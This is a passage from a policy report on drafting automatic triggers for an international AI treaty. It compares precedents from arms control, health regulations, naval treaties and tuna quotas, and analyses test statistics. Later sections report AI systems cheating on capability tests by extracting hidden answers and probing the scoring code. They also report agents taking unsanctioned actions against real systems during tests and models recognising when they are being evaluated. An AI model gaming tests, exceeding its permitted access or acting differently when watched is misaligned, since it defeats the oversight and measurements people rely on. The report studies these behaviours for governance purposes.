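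The best-known dispute concerns Zapad 2017, a joint exercise for which Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 below the threshold for mandatory observation. Several NATO governments said the real number was far higher, and Germany's defense minister put it above 100,000. Russia denied this. Belarus invited some foreign observers anyway, but on its own terms. Part of the disagreement was about what to count. The Vienna Document counts troops in one exercise under a single operational command, so a government can run several exercises side by side and report each separately. It also doesn't require advance notice of exercises called without warning to the troops involved.

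A precise number did not prevent any of this, and it gave governments something to aim below. A state must invite observers once an exercise reaches 13,000 troops, but it supplies the count itself, so by reporting a lower number it can avoid having to invite the observers who could check it. Other governments can demand inspections, but only a few each year. The Parliamentary Assembly proposed lowering the thresholds, which would cover more exercises but leave the same incentive to stay below the new number. *Vienna Document* mentions a later decision that provided for notice of some major exercises below the threshold, which at least weakens that incentive.

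### Disease outbreaks: a deadline that the reporting state starts

The International Health Regulations are legally binding and cover almost every country. Smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, new subtypes of human influenza and SARS must always be reported. For any other event, officials ask whether its health impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on trade or travel. They must report the event if at least two answers are yes. Some of the supporting questions are factual, such as whether foreign officials or international media have already asked about the event. Unlike a list of diseases, the four main questions can cover a disease that nobody has seen before.

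The weakness of the trigger in the International Health Regulations is its deadline. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* explains that a state has 24 hours to report an event after assessing it, but the Regulations set no time limit for the assessment. During negotiations on amendments, Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand all proposed a limit of 48 hours, according to a WHO compilation (2023). The version of Article 6 adopted in 2024, which the Council of the EU reproduces, still has none. Political approval can also take time. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the health department must sign off even a confirmed case of a listed disease before it is reported to WHO, though still within 24 hours of confirmation.

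Governments have often reported late or incompletely. *International Health Regulations*, an encyclopedia article, describes seven reviews of the West African Ebola epidemic that named poor compliance as a major reason for the slow response. It adds that governments may hesitate to report if they expect unjustified bans on travel and trade. In December 2019, WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from a statement on the city health commission's website and had to ask China for details. The Regulations require little more than a message, but sending it can reduce a country's tourism and exports, and the government that would face those losses decides when the 24-hour reporting period begins.

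### Battleships: a trigger that loosened the limits

Britain, France and the United States signed the 1936 naval treaty after Japan had walked out of the talks. They wanted to limit their battleships without being outgunned by a country that had not signed. The text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, handles this problem in two ways.

The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise automatically to 16 if any party to the earlier Washington treaty failed to accept the lower figure by April 1, 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose without anyone having to make an accusation. The United States gave its next battleships 16-inch guns. Britain had already designed its new class around 14-inch guns and kept them, which shows the risk of acting early on a limit that may not last.

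The treaty dealt with ship size through the escalator clause in Article 25. A party that wanted to exceed the 35,000-ton limit because of a non-party's ship had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why. The parties would then consult to keep any departures to a minimum, and after three months each was free to act. Navy General Board, a naval history site, describes the clause as a hedge, because a government needed solid evidence to accuse another of illegal building and did not have it. In early 1938 Japan refused to say whether it was building larger ships. The three governments invoked the clause that March and in June agreed on a new ceiling of 45,000 tons, which was still far below the size of the ships Japan was secretly building.

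The clause worked in the sense that the parties loosened their limits together and kept a ceiling. But it was easy to use because it let each navy build what it already wanted. It also compares well with the exception in Anthropic's current policy that does not require the company to delay if it cannot tell what its rivals are doing. Article 25 required a stated reason, a precise plan and a wait. Another article, on changes of circumstance, barred a party from citing other parties' construction if the treaty allowed it. The rule on cruisers was much looser. Any party that thought another power's cruisers affected its security could resume building larger ones as soon as it gave notice, and every other party then gained the same right.

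### Bluefin tuna: a formula agreed before the numbers came in

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) turned to a formula because its members could not agree on a catch limit. *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010) describes almost a decade of failure to set one and attributes it to uncertainty about the size of the stock. Scientists then built a set of computer models covering the plausible states of the fishery and tested candidate formulas against all of them. In 2011 the governments chose one. They needed to agree only on a rule that performed acceptably whichever model was right, not on how many fish there were.

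The present version of the procedure uses three measurements: a count of young fish from genetic tagging, an estimate of breeding adults from the family relationships among sampled fish, and the catch rate of Japanese longline boats. CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) shows the calculation for 2027 to 2029. The tagging result was neutral, the family data added 0.8 percent, and the catch rate added 36.1 percent. Together, these would have raised the existing limit of 20,647 tonnes by 7,633 tonnes. The procedure limits changes to 3,000 tonnes in either direction, so the recommended limit was 23,647 tonnes.

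Under CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure*, the scientific committee checks every year for exceptional circumstances, such as missing data or a measurement outside the range used in testing. If it finds any, it must judge how serious they are and advise the governments, which decide. The rules say this process is not a means of "tinkering" with the result. In 2012 an aerial survey found very few young fish, and the committee recommended more analysis but no change to the catch limit. It found exceptional circumstances again in 2025, because of changes to the tagging program, and in 2026, because the catch rate was unusually high, but it did not change its recommendation either time.

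The stock recovered from about 5 percent of its original spawning biomass in 2010 to about 20 percent in 2020, according to CCSBT. The formula plausibly contributed, but every limit it has produced since 2018 has matched or exceeded the one before, so there has been no recent test of whether governments would accept a deep cut. One of the formula's most influential inputs comes from the fleet of a country with one of the two largest quotas. The governments also still argue about how to divide the total. Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025) reports that they postponed adopting the new limit for a year while that dispute continued, although nobody contested the limit itself. They adopted it in 2026, along with changes to the rules on shares.

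### Why some triggers held and others did not

A countable quantity helped in the tuna and naval agreements, but the Vienna Document had one too. Scientists from several governments examine the tuna data together, and a small change in the data produces a small change in the allowed catch. Under the Vienna Document, by contrast, a government holding an exercise counts its own troops, and one extra battalion can oblige it to invite foreign observers.

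The default mattered at least as much. The Iran sanctions returned even though two permanent members of the Council opposed them, and the gun limit rose on a fixed date. The tuna formula has no such legal force, but a government that dislikes its result has to persuade the others to depart from it. But nothing happens under the Health Regulations until a government has completed its own assessment. If a participant's belief is enough to start the process, a hostile government can abuse the default by starting it without good cause, and the target then needs a majority to stop it.

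None of the five agreements offers a clear case of a government obeying a trigger that seriously harmed its own interests. An AI halt would require that, so this is the least encouraging part of the record for anyone drafting one. The tuna procedure limits how much a government can lose in one step. The naval clause gave the governments that invoked it something they wanted, and invoking the Iran clause mainly hurt Iran. When an honest report would hurt the government making it, as with disease outbreaks, reports came late.

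### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A clause on AI behavior would resemble the Health Regulations more than the agreements that worked better. The triggering event happens inside one country, whose government or companies learn of it first, and somebody has to judge whether it is serious. The computing power used to train an AI model can be counted, but it is a poorer guide to danger than tonnage or calibre. Those measured what navies feared, which was large ships with large guns, while two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in what they can do. AI researchers also lack anything like the tuna scientists' models, which governments could use to test a proposed threshold before adopting it.

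The Iran clause was aimed at a country without a Security Council veto, but an AI clause would have to bind the United States and China. Each could obstruct enforcement in the Council and would have a motive to use the trigger to slow the other down. Mistakes would also be harder to correct. The tuna commission can lower a limit that proves too high, but nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once others have copied them.

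The waiting periods in these agreements are also too long for AI. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the Critical level, so a 30-day period like the one in Resolution 2231 would have ended three days after the release. An AI halt would have to begin with the notice, and any vote would have to be about whether to lift the halt.

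## Writing the trigger

A trigger can set off a response without new negotiations only if rival governments would classify the same event the same way. Few proposed red lines are worded precisely enough for that. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), an article by a group of AI researchers and policy specialists, lists "No breaking into computer systems" among nine candidates. Under its criteria, a red line should be clear and measurable, obviously unacceptable to cross, and applied the same way everywhere. A treaty version might read, "No AI system may gain unauthorized access to computer systems." Few governments would object to that sentence, but their lawyers could disagree about the meaning of almost every word.

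*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the AI policy site of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), describes a way to narrow such arguments. Drafters start with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then work through cases until the gray area between them is negligible. Here, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) may open files its user has shared but may not take over a hospital's network. Six definitions would settle most cases in between. Their wording is open to negotiation, and any numbers are only examples.

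### From red line to trigger

A model by itself only produces output. It needs other software to log in to anything, so a developer could claim that its model had broken into nothing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* avoids this difficulty by assessing the whole system, including the tools, the interfaces and the scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model act over many steps. Groups of agents open another gap, because one agent can find a password and a second can use it. A definition that closes both might read:

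> An "AI system" is one or more AI models together with the software, tools and permissions through which they act. Agents that share a task, or pass one another information used in the act, count as one system.

Under this wording, one customer's badly built product could trigger the clause for a model that thousands of others use safely. The treaty can allow for this by requiring one response for the product and another for the underlying model.

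The trigger needs a definition of "breaking in" because the phrase suggests exploiting a software flaw, but an agent can also get in by tricking an employee into revealing a password. Deciding whether attempts should count is harder. A trigger that counts only successful break-ins depends on how good the victim's defenses are, while one that counts every probe will fire constantly because automated scanning of the internet is routine.

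Drafters also have to decide whether human involvement exempts an AI's actions from the trigger. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53, includes cyberattacks in its definition of catastrophic risk, but only if the AI acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision," according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. In a treaty, that wording would let a developer avoid the trigger by assigning somebody to watch. Under the stricter view in the World Economic Forum article, a behavioral red line holds even when the AI is carrying out a person's request.

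> A system "gains access" when it becomes able to read data, run commands or change settings on a computer, by any method and whether or not a person asked it to. It "tries to gain access" when it uses a password or an exploit against the computer, even if the attempt fails.

The definition leaves out an attack that floods a website with traffic until it fails, because the attacker never gets into the system. Negotiators who want to cover such attacks would need a separate trigger.

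Whether an act is authorized depends on whose permission counts. If a user's or developer's instruction were enough, ordering a break-in would make it authorized. The treaty also can't leave the definition to each country's criminal law, because the trigger would then differ between countries.

> Access is "unauthorized" if the system bypasses a password, a permission setting or another technical barrier without the consent of whoever is entitled to control the computer. Consent covers only the computers and the period it names.

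The second sentence covers security testing, where a client may agree to an attack on one server and the agent then moves on to a supplier's server. The reference to technical barriers excludes an agent that only ignores a website's terms of use.

Intelligence services make the trigger hard to write. Several governments deliberately break into foreign computers, and they would not sign a clause that halted an AI system for doing so on their orders. The narrowest exception would cover an operation that a named official had ordered in advance against a specific target. A government could abuse this exception by claiming afterward that a runaway system had been following orders, but it would then be admitting to a deliberate attack, which a flat ban could cover.

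Without some minimum severity, the clause could halt a country's leading AI system because an agent had used a colleague's saved password to check a calendar. The California bill sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A threshold that high would make the trigger useless as a warning. Nobody could add up the damage until long after the event, whereas the type of target is known much sooner. Small intrusions also accumulate, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites a comparison of Californian and EU rules that found no mechanism for combining related incidents that each fell below the threshold.

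> Access is "serious" if the target is on an agreed list (power, water, hospitals, banks, government networks, and computers that store or monitor AI models), or if one system gains access to ten or more computers in 30 days.

The setting is hard to define because an event can happen in a test and in the real world at once. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to the *Mapping* paper. If the clause exempted tests, a developer could describe any break-in as a test that had gone wrong, but if it covered all tests, ordinary security research would trigger it every day.

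> The trigger applies in training, testing, internal use and release. In a test, it covers any computer, real or simulated, that the test plan does not name as a target, and a simulated hospital counts as a hospital.

A tester therefore cannot excuse a break-in by pointing to vague instructions, because every machine that the plan does not name is off limits.

The last definition concerns evidence. A developer could defeat the trigger by keeping no records, or by demanding proof that the system "meant" to break in. As the cases of Claude Opus 4 and Astra showed, developers themselves often act on suspicion, and the operative sentence can require the same of states:

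> A party shall begin the required response when it has reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has gained, or tried to gain, serious unauthorized access to a computer. The party need not establish why the system did so. If the computer's owner credibly reports such access and the developer has no records that rule it out, the party shall presume that it took place.

Rivals could exploit the presumption by making false accusations, so the report has to be credible. No definition can settle who judges its credibility or how often tests give wrong answers, because these are problems of proof.

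### Capability, test behavior or incident

The trigger drafted above is a behavior trigger, so an event in a test or in the real world can set it off. The same red line could have a capability trigger instead.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | When it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown capability: in a test, the system gets into a well-defended network without human help | Systems that criminals could misuse or that could do great damage if they acted on their own | Weaker systems that break into poorly defended computers; whether a capable system would do so unprompted | Earliest, possibly during training |
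| Behavior in a test: the system enters a computer that the test plan did not name | A tendency to ignore limits, even in a system of modest ability | Systems that behave better when they detect a test; situations that nobody thought to test | Before release, if testing comes first |
| Incident in the world: the system enters a real computer without the owner's consent | Failures that the tests did not reveal | Break-ins that nobody notices or traces to an AI system | After a victim has suffered the intrusion |

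Each kind of trigger also needs different institutions. The *Mapping* paper notes that a ban on a capability implies testing in advance, while a ban on an outcome relies on incident reports and liability. A government without a competent testing body could therefore use only the incident trigger.

If negotiators had set the capability trigger for this red line at OpenAI's Critical level, Astra would have met it in September 2026, and so would every later model of equal strength. The trigger would then no longer distinguish models that stay within their permissions from those that do not. It would still be useful for deciding how strong the safeguards around a whole generation of models should be.

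The incident trigger is the easiest to get through a legislature, at least in a weak form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the "critical safety incidents" that large developers must normally report within 15 days. They include theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, but only where death or bodily injury results. A California Legislature analysis records that amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Under this definition, an agent could spend a month inside a power company's network without triggering a report if nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below the catastrophic level. New York planned an earlier trigger, according to ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*, which would require reporting a potential risk of serious harm before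 anything happens.

*AI Red Lines*, a research agenda posted on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, warns that humanity may pass a point of no return without noticing and without a large warning event. It concludes that a useful red line has to come before that point. This is a strong reason not to rely on incidents alone as triggers. A treaty could use all three triggers and attach a heavier response to the later ones, since a break-in that has already happened leaves less room for doubt. A Chinese proposal for graded levels is one model for this.

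### Karnofsky's criteria and candidates

Drafters also have to decide which dangers deserve a trigger at all. The fullest public attempt comes from Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president. He sets five criteria:

1. The capability adds to the risks that society already faces, by some plausible route.
2. Cutting the risk to a low level may need measures that are costly or take long preparation. If a cheap fix exists, developers should apply it straight away.
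3. Without those measures, the damage could be very high. He looks for a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in losses, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, after allowing for society's own countermeasures. AI-assisted fraud may fail this criterion, because banks would respond to early cases by improving detection.
4. The description is specific enough to guide a "limit eval," the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so.
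5. The capability might arrive fairly soon.

Karnofsky's main addition to company practice is the limit eval, the hardest practical test for a capability. Companies rely mostly on easier tests. Once a model passes the limit eval, no further evidence is available, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability. He offers six candidates.

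| Capability | Hardest practical test |
|---|---|
| Guiding a nonexpert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials |
| Raising several moderately funded state weapons programs to the level of a well-funded team of top experts in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need the best specialists |
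| Raising a moderately funded state's remote cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services | Cyber specialists use the model to attack organizations that have agreed to it |
| Dramatically speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws | Researchers work with the model, and testers measure how much faster they find flaws |
| Making professional persuasion far more cost-effective | Persuasion experts try to beat the usual cost per changed vote in a randomized trial |
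| Doing all the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeding up AI progress compared with 2022–2024 | The model attempts real research tasks, or developers track whether progress is accelerating |

Karnofsky calls this a sketch and does not claim to show that any of the six candidates justifies the burden it would impose. He is least confident about persuasion and the two cyber candidates. He uses the 2017 NotPetya attack, which cost an estimated $10 billion, as his benchmark for damage from software flaws. He also thinks defenders might gain as much as attackers from models that can find such flaws.

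The unauthorized-access trigger fits these criteria poorly, because one break-in, even at a bank, would rarely cost $10 billion. The case for the trigger is that a break-in is evidence that the system may ignore other limits too. Karnofsky partly allows for this kind of evidence when he treats strong persuasion as a possible warning sign of worse abilities. He also counts assurance against "rogue" AI (systems that seek power against their makers' wishes) among the difficult measures that justify committing in advance. A behavior trigger therefore needs a different damage criterion, based on how much harm the same tendency could do in a more capable system with wider access.

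### Six domains, and the choice between a trigger and a ban

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that two nonprofits launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Its organizers ran six workshops and say the same six domains came up independently in every one: loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, children's safety, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

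"Independently" is probably too strong. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), an earlier gathering at the UN directly informed one of these meetings, which brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. The Future Society also helps run the campaign. Other bodies have partly different lists. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, which represents national parliaments, names four areas that all fall within the six. Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organization, names biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and AI built to manipulate or exploit. Only the last clearly overlaps with the six.

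An if-then clause suits a danger that a developer may discover in its own system without having chosen it. A flat ban is better for dangerous things that a government or company decides to do, because it marks the conduct as wrong.

| Domain | Better form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Capability trigger | A model trained for ordinary science may acquire the ability unintentionally |
| Loss of control | Behavior trigger | No state intends it, and early signs can appear in tests |
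| Offensive cyber | Behavior and capability triggers, with a ban on deliberate attacks | The same skills serve defenders, and systems can misuse them unprompted |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Flat ban | A military chooses whether to use a weapon without human control |
| Mass manipulation | Flat ban on the use; a capability trigger for review only | The harm depends on who runs the campaign, and measures of persuasion are disputed |
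| Children's safety | Flat ban | No quantity of AI-generated child sexual abuse material is acceptable |

The first three still need careful wording. The World Economic Forum article warns that advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because advice that is effective for one user may be useless to another. Karnofsky would fix the user's education, time and money in advance. On loss of control, the OECD site's post says that "power-seeking" could include asking for more computing power to finish a harmless task, whereas self-replication involves identifiable actions that testers can look for. A trigger based on an AI copying itself without permission is therefore more practical, although OpenAI and Anthropic both found that the ability to copy was, on its own, a poor indicator of danger.

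The campaign's sample wording on cyber has another difficulty. Part of it would prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents whose discovery and use of unknown flaws "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles." Whether an agent crosses that line depends partly on how quickly software companies repair flaws, so an agent could become prohibited or permitted without changing.

### Conditions met without a halt

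Even a well-drafted trigger is worth little if governments explain it away once a system meets it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short post on an AI risk forum, argues that something like this has already happened. It imagines a commitment that people might have written in 2020, promising a pause if an AI system did any of three things: showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behavior, or pretended to share its developers' aims; broke out of containment in a toy example; or showed some ability to act as an agent. The post says AI systems have since done or nearly done all three. It concludes that developers should act as though they had made the promise and pause until, at a minimum, safety researchers agree on what measures are needed and developers have put them fully in place. The post accepts that people may dispute whether systems have really met the conditions, but argues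 that a system which looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to pause.

The condition on agents was a badly chosen trigger. It would have halted work on software that books travel and corrects code. It also fails at least two of Karnofsky's criteria, since acting as an agent does not by itself threaten very high damage or call for difficult safeguards. Breaking out of a toy environment is a better sign of trouble, but the environment may have been built so that escape was easy. The post's list was also written in hindsight, so it cannot show that anyone in 2020 would have agreed to it.

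Deception is harder to dismiss as a trigger, because a system that misleads its testers undermines the evidence for every other trigger. That was as good a reason for caution in 2020 as it is now. But the wording "what looks like deceptive behavior" is too loose. A usable trigger would need a tighter condition, such as a system repeatedly giving its testers false accounts of its own actions.

The reply is also flawed because people can use it every time. Once a system has met a condition and no disaster has followed, the condition looks too cautious in hindsight, whether or not it was. A reader of the post compared its proposal to a remedy for the "boiling frog" problem, in which nobody reacts to a danger that grows gradually. Company practice gives this concern some support. Anthropic replaced its threshold for automated AI research two weeks after reporting that it was becoming difficult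 to rule out having crossed it. The new threshold may well have been better, but an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic was fixing a flawed threshold or avoiding its commitment.

States could reduce this problem by recording, next to each trigger, why they chose it and what evidence would show that it was set too low. If a system met the trigger, a government that wanted to dismiss the trigger would have to produce that evidence, rather than just point out that nothing terrible had happened yet.

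### Precise wording and broad wording

Every definition in the example requires a choice between a precise term, which a party can stay just short of, and a broad one, which parties can dispute. "Ten or more computers in 30 days" gives a developer a reason to stop counting at nine, much as the Vienna Document's troop thresholds gave governments a number to stay under. Without the list defining "serious", a government could call almost any intrusion by its own systems minor and almost any intrusion by a rival's systems grave. Some laws use training compute as a substitute trigger, which is more precise than either term but does not measure conduct.

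Whether a definition should be broad or precise depends on what the drafter is trying to prevent. Attackers, including AI systems, find new methods, so the definition of the act should be broad and cover access "by any method." Governments look for excuses, so the definitions of consent and of the target should be precise. But a precise test is easier to train for. If developers know exactly which simulated computers the testers use, a model can learn to leave those alone and still enter others. The treaty should therefore fix what the test measures and keep the particular tasks secret.

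No list will cover every serious case, so an AI clause could pair its list with a general test, as the International Health Regulations do. A listed event would trigger the halt automatically, while an unlisted event that appeared serious would trigger only notice and joint examination. Some dangerous events would therefore not bring an immediate halt, but this is probably still the better design, because a government is unlikely to accept a clause under which a rival's interpretation of "serious" could stop its most advanced AI work.

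## Establishing that the trigger has been crossed

A test result, such as an AI system succeeding in three of ten attempts, obliges a government to act only if the parties to the treaty have agreed in advance how such results will be used to decide whether the trigger has been crossed. Without such rules, the parties would argue about each result after seeing it, and a government facing a halt could nearly always find some fault in the test.

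The rules have to settle five things:

1. When each party must test its systems.
2. What procedure the testers follow, including the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring.
3. How large a buffer to leave below the level believed to be dangerous.
4. Who declares that a system has crossed the trigger.
5. What happens by default if the result is unclear, the parties disagree or nobody ran the test.

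### When a party must test

Most proposals for international agreements use training compute to choose which models to regulate, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). The cutoffs listed in the review range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but it is a workable way to decide which models to test, because a government can count it before anyone has examined the model.

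One test before release would not be enough. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated network attacks. By May it had tested a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development, which did markedly better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that large jumps in ability do not always need a new model release. The treaty should therefore require tests before internal use, before release, after any substantial change to the model or its tools, and at fixed intervals in between. If a party misses a test, the treaty should treat the trigger as crossed, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid a finding would be to skip the test.

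Testers also need enough access for their results to be useful. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the finished model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without its usual safeguards) and the model's unedited reasoning. A treaty could require at least that much access.

### Ten runs against a 50 percent threshold

AISI's main network test, "The Last Ones," is a simulated corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. The newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

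Suppose a treaty set the threshold at a 50 percent success rate. Ten runs would give only a rough estimate of a model's true rate. With three successes, the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result) is about 7 to 65 percent. With six, it is about 26 to 88 percent. Both intervals include 50 percent, so whether the threshold counts as crossed depends on the rule the treaty uses to decide.

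| Rule for declaring a crossing | April: 3 of 10 | May: 6 of 10 | Successes needed in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measured rate is at least 50 percent | Not crossed | Crossed | 5 |
| The whole interval is above 50 percent | Not crossed | Not crossed | 9 |
| The interval includes or exceeds 50 percent | Crossed | Crossed | 2 |

A treaty that specifies only "50 percent" leaves this choice open, and two governments could draw opposite conclusions from the same ten runs. The choice also determines who bears the burden of proof. If the whole interval must be above the threshold, the burden falls on whoever alleges a crossing. It falls on the developer if the interval only has to reach the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted that burden when they said they could not rule a capability out.

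Narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points either way would take about 96 runs. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per run, so 96 runs could use nearly 10 billion. A government could probably afford that, but the runs still couldn't reliably show whether a model with a true rate of 45 or 55 percent had crossed the threshold.

Even an exact success rate might not show whether the trigger has been crossed. The simulated network has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. If the treaty's capability trigger refers to well-defended networks, as the version drafted earlier does, this test could serve as a warning but could not establish that the trigger has been crossed. AISI plans to add defenders to its future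 tests.

A behavior trigger raises a different problem, because one serious break-in is enough to meet it. Testers have to show that break-ins almost never happen, and clean runs are weak evidence of that. After 300 runs without a break-in, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100. At that rate, a system used a million times would commit about 10,000 break-ins.

### One model with three time horizons

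METR measures a model's software ability by its "time horizon," which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code in its early submissions to find out how METR would test the final one.

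| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. If a treaty had set the threshold at 50 hours, the model would have been clearly below it, impossible to place, or far above it, depending on a scoring choice rather than on chance. The model was also near the limit of what the test could measure. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

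Each way of scoring is reasonable. A model that steals an answer hasn't shown whether it can do the work, but leaving those attempts out removes the data on several of the long tasks that matter most. For a treaty, it is more important that the parties choose a method before anyone runs the test than that they choose the best one. Cheating should also be recorded separately, because if a model got past a technical barrier to reach hidden files, the same run might count as a failure under a capability trigger and as a crossing under a behavior trigger.

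METR still judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the model below even the lower High threshold. These judgments may well be right, but a rival government would be asked to accept a finding based partly on the developer's figures, after the independent measurement had failed.

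### A biology trial that could not settle a doubling

The best public evidence on whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial close to the experiment that Karnofsky thought ideal but mostly impractical. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on harmless tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half also had the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

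Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). So few people finished that we can conclude very little from the comparison. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 percent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

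They then pooled the results of all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. If a treaty's trigger were "doubles a novice's chance of success," the trial could not show whether it had been crossed. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 600 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent.

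A larger trial would not produce results any sooner. Hong and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, six months after the last session. They warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate of the risk from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial, and participants could use those too, so the result cannot be attributed to any one system, but a halt has to apply to a particular system. In practice, treaty parties would use quick tests to decide whether to act and slow trials like this one to check whether the quick tests are valid.

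### Abilities that the test fails to bring out

More runs and more participants reduce random error but not bias. One common bias arises when testers fail to get the system's best performance, for example because they word requests badly or give it too few tools. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky proposes giving skilled people the time and resources to get the strongest performance they can.

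Participants in the biology trial had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with access to it never uploaded an image for a model to examine. They also had trouble getting correct genetic sequences from the models. People who used AI more did no better in the one task where the researchers could check, so more use would not have been enough without more skill. A terrorist group with a practiced AI user might get more help than the average participant did.

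A fixed procedure can make this bias worse. For one set of cyber tests, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. AISI says this limit understates what the models can do. Without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. In the network simulations, results were still improving at 100 million tokens.

Treaty testers could run both kinds of test. A capped test would show the trend, while the finding would rest on the best result skilled testers could get within a larger budget set by the treaty. That budget should reflect what a serious attacker could spend. If it were unlimited, the state developing the model could fairly object that the model looked dangerous only because the testers had spent more than any real attacker would.

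Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. Karnofsky points out that a model may have memorized similar tasks from its training data. That is another reason to keep the tasks secret, though the state developing the model would then need some other way to check that they were fair.

### Systems that recognize a test

A system may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, each company's newest did best.

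This shows that, when asked, models can usually tell whether they are being tested. Li and colleagues leave open whether models act on this unprompted, and the evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes experiments in which researchers changed a model's internal sense of being tested and its safety-related behavior shifted, though the size and direction of the shift varied across models. It also cites work in which adding or removing written thoughts about being tested had little effect on the answers of openly available models. Studies cited in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) link such thoughts to more refusals and inflated safety scores. The effect therefore occurs in some models, but nobody can yet tell negotiators how much to correct a test result for it.

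The error can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave in a test because it recognizes that nothing it does there has real consequences. A government that disliked a result could claim that its system had misbehaved for this reason. The definition drafted earlier, under which a simulated hospital counts as a hospital, rules out that excuse but causes some false alarms.

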